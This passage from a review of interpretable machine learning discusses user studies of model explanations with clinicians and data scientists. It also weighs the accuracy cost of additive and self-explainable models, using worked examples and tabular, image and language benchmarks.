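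Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant harm when the model was wrong, and they concluded that its errors didn't mislead the doctors. That conclusion is too strong, because each task included only 15 images that the model got wrong, which gave 90 decisions by six people.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used a similar design with ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, who estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. Their model also has built-in explanations, but these compare parts of the image with parts of training images instead of showing contributions. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days without the model to 15.7 with its prediction and 14.3 with the explanation as well. The second improvement wasn't significant ($p = 0.6$). The model's average error was 9.4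 days, so the clinicians, like the apartment buyers, would have done better by copying its predictions.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made worse estimates with explanations than with the prediction alone. Those who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence slightly but had no significant effect on their trust in the model or their reliance on it. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their own practice.

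Studies that ask people about trust often report more favourable results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5% compared with the prediction alone. But their trust was nearly the same when the system displayed high certainty (6.95) as when it displayed low certainty (6.96). *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 nurses and physicians reported more trust and better understanding after seeing post-hoc explanations, especially those that score each feature. All five patients in that study were high-risk cases that the model had correctly flagged, so the increase in trust doesn't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a false alarm.

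### Finding faults in the model

Additive models owe much of their reputation to experts who spotted the faulty asthma curve in the pneumonia model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists would notice such problems in unfamiliar data. Caruana, who had published the pneumonia case, was a co-author.

Researchers planted several faults in census data about income. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the age curve. Eleven data scientists at a technology company then explored a model trained on these data. Six used plots of an additive model built from boosted trees, and five used SHAP plots of an ordinary boosted-tree model with nearly the same accuracy.

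| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to decide how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding the problem, so the scoring was generous. The two problems that most people found are easy to notice without a plot, since anyone can doubt a model trained on data from 1994. One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Everyone was given plots, so the experiment can't show whether the plots helped.

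A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience compared an additive model with SHAP, a post-hoc method. Participants given the additive model answered more questions about their plots correctly than those given SHAP, and found the work less demanding. Additive models therefore have a measured advantage in readability, at least over SHAP.

Some participants saw manipulated plots that swapped the names of the most and least important features. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, particularly if they used the additive model. But few voiced suspicion, and the group rated the model's readiness for deployment about as highly as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it favourably.

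Most participants also didn't know what the plots measured. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis of the feature plots, and only 5.6% could do so for the plots explaining single predictions. About half didn't understand these axes at all, and many mistook the scores for predictions or labels. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues had given everyone a tutorial, so a short introduction is apparently not enough.

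The apartment study contains a more encouraging example. Its researchers saw from the weight for bathrooms that the model would overprice a small apartment with many of them, and they designed their test cases around that error. Seeing the same weights made participants less likely to correct the error, but they were trying to price one apartment after another, not looking for a fault in the model as the researchers were.

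Experts may not be able to tell whether an attention map shows a fault in the model. In *Multiple Instance Learning for the Detection of Lymph Node and Omental Metastases* (2025), two pathologists saw that a model gave more attention to normal lymph node tissue than to the cancer. The model might have relied on the wrong tissue, or it might have used the normal tissue as evidence against cancer, and the attention weights don't show which. In *Prediction of tumor origin in cancers of unknown primary origin* (2024), five pathologists judged that the maps captured the main area of tumour cells 87.7% of the time. That makes the maps plausible, but neither study tested whether attention maps helped anyone correct a model or make a better diagnosis.

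### From the laboratory to real work

Most participants in the two largest studies had no expert knowledge to combine with the explanation. Kim and colleagues chose birds and hid the species' names to keep people from using prior knowledge. This isolates the effect of the map, but an ornithologist who sees a bright spot on the wing can also consider whether the wing distinguishes the two species.

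Researchers also simplify explanations so that people can follow them. HIVE included two models that compare image parts with training examples, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants never saw the similarity scores these models use. Kim and colleagues had removed such details after pilot studies in which one model's full explanation overwhelmed people. The poor results may therefore understate how much the full explanations would help a patient expert, but they are probably a fair guide to how a casual user would do.

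The studies with clinicians used experts but changed the conditions of their work. Two thirds of the retinal images in the reader study showed disease, compared with 27% in the collection they came from. The model was wrong on 25% of the study's images, against about 9% of its normal test images. Doctors who rarely encounter an error may check the boxes less carefully. The sonographers had to judge age by eye, although in practice they measure the foetus. None of these studies followed people who used the same model for months, long enough to learn its weaknesses or stop looking at the explanations.

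## What transparency costs in accuracy

A self-explainable model can lose accuracy because of poor optimisation, lost pretraining or a lack of computing time, which are problems that researchers can reduce. An additive model can also lose accuracy because it cannot represent interactions, and no amount of data or training removes this limitation. For simple functions, we can calculate exactly how much accuracy the model loses as a result.

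### The variance an additive model misses

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and take the function

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$$

The three terms are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the variance of $f$ is 3. The best additive approximation is $x_1 + x_2$, because knowing one feature alone doesn't help to predict the product. This approximation explains two thirds of the variance. If the target is $x_1x_2$ alone, the best additive model is a constant and explains none of the variance.

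| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ | Additive approximation of $f$ | $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The function $f$ is 3 if both features are positive and −1 otherwise, and the additive model is off by 1 at every input. Leaving out the interaction therefore leaves a third of the variance unexplained in regression. But if the task is only to detect when both features are positive, the additive model makes no mistakes, because its score exceeds 1 only in that case. If the class is instead $x_1x_2$, logistic regression gives both features a weight of zero and does no better than chance.

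The loss in accuracy also depends on how common each value is. If each feature is +1 in 90% of cases, an additive model explains 78% of the variance of $x_1x_2$, compared with none when both values are equally common. The two features are then rarely negative together, so when either is negative, the product almost always is too.

Pairwise terms would recover $f$ completely, but they explain none of the variance of $x_1x_2x_3$ when the three features are independent and balanced.

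### Noise and small samples

Most real outcomes also depend on things that the data don't record. If we add random noise with a variance of 9 to $f$, a perfect model has a mean squared error of 9 and the best additive model has one of 10. The additive model's RMSE is then 3.16 instead of 3, which is 5% higher. With a noise variance of 99, it would be only 0.5% higher than the perfect model's.

With little data, leaving out interactions can even improve accuracy. In least-squares regression, each extra coefficient raises the expected squared error by roughly $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ the number of examples. Suppose there are 46 features, and only one of the 1,035 possible pairwise products matters, as in $f$. With a noise variance of 9 and 5,000 examples, including all the products removes 1 from the squared error, but estimating their coefficients adds about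 2. With 50,000 examples, estimating them adds only about 0.2, so including the products lowers the error. Practical algorithms need fewer examples because they select or shrink the pair terms, but the same tradeoff applies.

### Costs of training and computation

Sometimes a restricted model could represent a good solution, but training doesn't find it. For example, the rationale model of Lei and colleagues could do well or badly on the same task depending only on the random seed.

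Other accuracy losses occur because a new architecture can't use existing trained weights. Arya and colleagues converted trained networks into B-cos networks, which were more accurate on average than B-cos networks trained from scratch, so part of the earlier loss came from the training rather than the architecture.

Interpretable models can be slower to train but faster at making predictions. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tabular data, compared EBMs with LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program without an additive constraint. Training and tuning took a median of about 1,330 seconds per 1,000 rows for an EBM and 420 for LightGBM. Once tuned, the EBM made 1,000 predictions in 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.33 for LightGBM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that interpretable models which explicitly optimise for a sparse structure take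 significantly longer to train, and calls this an "interpretability tax".

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it "a myth" that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her argument is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, where she says complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones. She also argues that people who understand a model can find and fix problems in the data, which improves the next model.

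The word "necessarily" makes the claim easy to defend. One data set on which a transparent model does best is enough to prove it, but that doesn't show how often transparency reduces accuracy or by how much. The argument about fixing data is plausible, but the gain may not appear on the usual test, as with the corrected asthma curve.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) supports simple models by citing an older result by Hand. On a well-known collection of data sets, simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. That gap can still mean many more mistakes. If guessing is wrong 50% of the time and a complex model 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong 14% of the time, so it makes 40% more mistakes. The paper's practical advice is better than the statistic.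 It recommends starting with a linear model, moving on to a GAM and then to more complex models, and measuring what each step gains.

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) argue that if a large share of the models an algorithm could choose have an error within a small margin of the best, at least one of those accurate models is likely to be simple. Researchers call the models within this margin the Rashomon set.

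This argument depends on simple models being spread widely enough among the others. For example, a neural network can compute $x_1x_2$ exactly with infinitely many sets of weights, but no additive model comes close. Noise makes the argument much stronger. With a noise variance of 99, the additive version of $f$ has a squared error only 1% above the minimum, so it belongs to the Rashomon set for any margin of 1% or more. Outcomes such as reoffending are hard for any model to predict, which may be why simple models often do well on them.

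If many models are nearly equally good, however, a simple model we find is only one candidate. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes how GAMs with similar accuracy can have very different curves, and addresses how to choose one that suits a particular user. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, reviews the ways data fail to determine the curves and urges restraint in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. A small loss of accuracy is therefore not necessarily worth accepting, since the reader may get only one of several possible explanations.

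Others doubt that results from tables apply to other kinds of data. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that GAMs remain competitive on tabular data because the columns have no natural order. Swapping two columns loses no information, whereas swapping pixels or words destroys the structure that gives an image or sentence its meaning. They expect GAMs to lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate. Samek and colleagues note that scientists have often accepted worse predictions from linear models for the sake of interpretability.

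A good transparent model also doesn't help someone who needs an explanation of an existing black box. Samek and colleagues object that the transparent model would have to copy the black box everywhere, and their objection applies even if the two agree on every class. The additive approximation of $f$ detects the first row of the table perfectly. But if $x_2$ is −1 and $x_1$ changes from +1 to −1, the approximation falls by 2 while $f$ doesn't change, so the approximation is wrong as an explanation of $f$.

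### Comparisons on many tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. Their extensive search for good settings, with cross-validation, took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Many of the same researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier comparison of five GAMs with six other models, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. Like Rudin's claim, this conclusion rules out only a trade-off that holds everywhere.

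*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review, covers many more data sets (430, from 143 papers) and found no consistent advantage for either GAMs or neural networks. But most of the networks were tiny, with a median of 21 parameters according to the insurance pricing blog Burning Cost (2026). A network with four inputs and three hidden units has 19. The review therefore mainly shows that GAMs can keep up with very small networks.

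The blog also reports that 76 to 97% of the variation in relative performance was between papers, and concludes that the result depended more on which team ran the comparison than on the models. Papers also differ in their data and subject, so I wouldn't attribute all of that variation to the teams. Still, with so much variation between papers, a single favourable comparison is weak evidence.

TabArena avoids some of these problems by running all the models under one protocol. Its 51 data sets have between about 500 and 250,000 training rows. Each tunable model gets one default setting and 200 random ones, and the benchmark also tests weighted averages of models with different settings. EBMs did badly here, but careless testing is very unlikely to be the reason. Their developers supplied the range of settings, which can include pairwise terms, and a few EBM runs exceeded the one-hour limit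 without being cut off, which helped their results slightly.

The benchmark rates models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model with a 400-point lead should beat the other ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings, which averages many decision trees, is fixed at 1,000. Elo ignores the size of each win, so Erickson and colleagues also report "improvability", which is how far the best method's error on each data set is below the model's, as a percentage of the model's error, averaged over the data sets. For two classes, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

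In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues published a table of 99 entries in October 2026, with their own company's model in 11th place. The table below shows selected models, each at its best setting. Kumo-Tabular is a pretrained tabular model, a network that has learned from many other tables, many of them artificial. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

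| Model | Elo, all 51 data sets | Improvability | Elo, 13 regression data sets | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 17.1% | 1,514 | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,149 | 16.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% | 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | – | – |

The Elo gap of 156 points implies that LightGBM beats the EBM about 71% of the time, but usually not by much. If the best method's error is 100, LightGBM's improvability of 17.1% corresponds to an error of 121 and the EBM's 20.6% to an error of 126, so the EBM's error is roughly 4% higher. Where LightGBM has an AUC of 0.900, the EBM would have about 0.896. Many users would accept that loss of accuracy to get readable curves.

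The EBM gives up more accuracy in regression, where LightGBM should beat it 89% of the time and its error is about 7% higher. One possible reason, given the function $f$, is that an additive model can rank cases correctly and still miss their exact values. The ratings are uncertain, though, because they come from only 13 regression data sets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* ranks EBMs among the best interpretable methods for regression, so switching to another interpretable model wouldn't usually close this gap.

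Pretrained models have made the total gap much larger. By the same rough conversion, the EBM's error is about 20% above Kumo-Tabular's. Leaving out interactions can't explain most of that difference, because LightGBM has no such restriction and is also far behind. The EBM and LightGBM both learn each table from scratch. Kumo-Tabular may also detect interactions that LightGBM misses, so the effects of pretraining and interactions are hard to separate completely. Developers of pretrained models publish many of the current results, but their figures agree fairly well. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives its own model a rating of 1,866, and Cheng and colleagues give it 1,859.

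These are averages, and a transparent model can still be the best choice for a particular data set. In the original results of Erickson and colleagues, an EBM had the lowest error of all entries on two of the 51 data sets.

The EBMs in TabArena are also slightly less readable than a single EBM. By default, the benchmark averages eight copies trained on different parts of the data, and the best entry also averages across several settings. An average of additive models is still additive for regression, but classification ensembles usually average probabilities, so the result is no longer exactly additive on the logit scale. A single EBM with an exact explanation might perform a little worse.

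### How tuning and easy data hide the cost

Cheng and colleagues' table also shows how much the result can depend on tuning. With default settings, the EBM has a rating of 1,192 and LightGBM 1,184, so the cost of transparency seems to disappear. The other combinations give very different answers:

| EBM | LightGBM | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | EBM, 51% |
| Tuned and averaged | Default | EBM, 60% |
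| Tuned and averaged | Tuned and averaged | LightGBM, 71% |
| Default | Tuned and averaged | LightGBM, 78% |

Researchers who tune their own method carefully and run the competitor with default settings could reach either conclusion without reporting a false number.

Even with equal tuning, EBMs and LightGBM differ in more than the interactions they allow. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) better isolates the effect of interactions on accuracy. It trains the same boosting program with maximum tree depths from 1 to 5 and tries 30 random settings for each depth. A tree of depth 1 uses a single feature, so the sum of many such trees is an additive model. Depth 2 adds interactions between pairs, and each further level allows one more feature to interact. The program and the tuning effort stay the same, so differences in accuracy mostly reflect the interactions.

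The choice of data also affects how much accuracy a transparent model appears to lose. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept only 51. They removed duplicates, tables derived from images, data with leaks and data that nobody had published for a real prediction task. Many in the last group were simple, and other studies had solved some of them trivially. Of the 196 data sets in one earlier benchmark, only 13 met their criteria. Almost any model comes close to the maximum accuracy on an easy data set, so even a severely restricted model appears to lose nothing. The OCT scans in the SoftCAM experiments have this problem, because the ordinary networks were already 99.4% accurate.

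### Images and text

For images and text, how much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on what its terms are allowed to use. The table puts the results for B-cos networks and Backpacks on a common scale, as the rise in error or perplexity. All the self-explainable models in it date from 2024 to 2026.

| Task and model | Unconstrained | Self-explainable | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 with improved training, converted to B-cos | 19.1% errors | 22.7% errors | 19% |
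| ImageNet: ViT-L, converted to B-cos | 24.2% errors | 24.5% errors | 1% |
| Film reviews: BERT, converted to B-cos with extra pretraining | 5.9% errors | 8.2% errors | 39% |
| Next token: transformer and differential Backpack, 70 million parameters | Perplexity 21.09 | Perplexity 23.52 | 12% |
| Next token: transformer and differential Backpack, 350 million parameters | Perplexity 18.02 | Perplexity 19.96 | 11% |

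The 1% increase for ViT-L is less impressive than it looks because the baseline is weak. Although ViT-L is a large network, it makes more errors in this comparison than a well-trained ResNet-50. The baseline matters just as much for ResNet-50, where the conversion did not reduce accuracy relative to the model with the original training.

B-cos networks can stay this close to ordinary networks in accuracy partly because their coefficients depend on the whole image. Stricter limits generally reduce accuracy more. BagNet, whose terms depend only on small patches, loses about 5 points of top-5 accuracy compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, and Sum-of-Parts makes almost three times as many errors as its backbone. Unpenalised SoftCAM does not, in principle, reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy, but each of its terms can still depend on the entire image.

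Any network can be made "transparent" without losing accuracy if we ignore this difference, since the right coefficients turn every black box into an exact sum. A claim that transparency doesn't reduce accuracy therefore means little until we know what each term can depend on. Surveys don't always make this easy to see. Ji and colleagues put attention models, B-cos networks and neural additive models in one broad category, attribution-based methods, although they list separate constraints for each. Only the additive models have to compute each term from its own feature.

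The language models in the table allow the fairest comparison, since each pair has about the same number of parameters. The relative gap hardly changed when the models became five times larger. If perplexity falls smoothly between the two transformer sizes, a transformer with roughly 120 million parameters would match the differential Backpack with 350 million, so the Backpack would need about three times as many parameters to reach the same perplexity. This estimate uses only two points and assumes that both sizes had comparable training.

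Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from the parameters that the sense vectors take up rather than from the sum itself, so storing the senses more compactly might recover much of it. Nobody has shown this at the size of current large language models.
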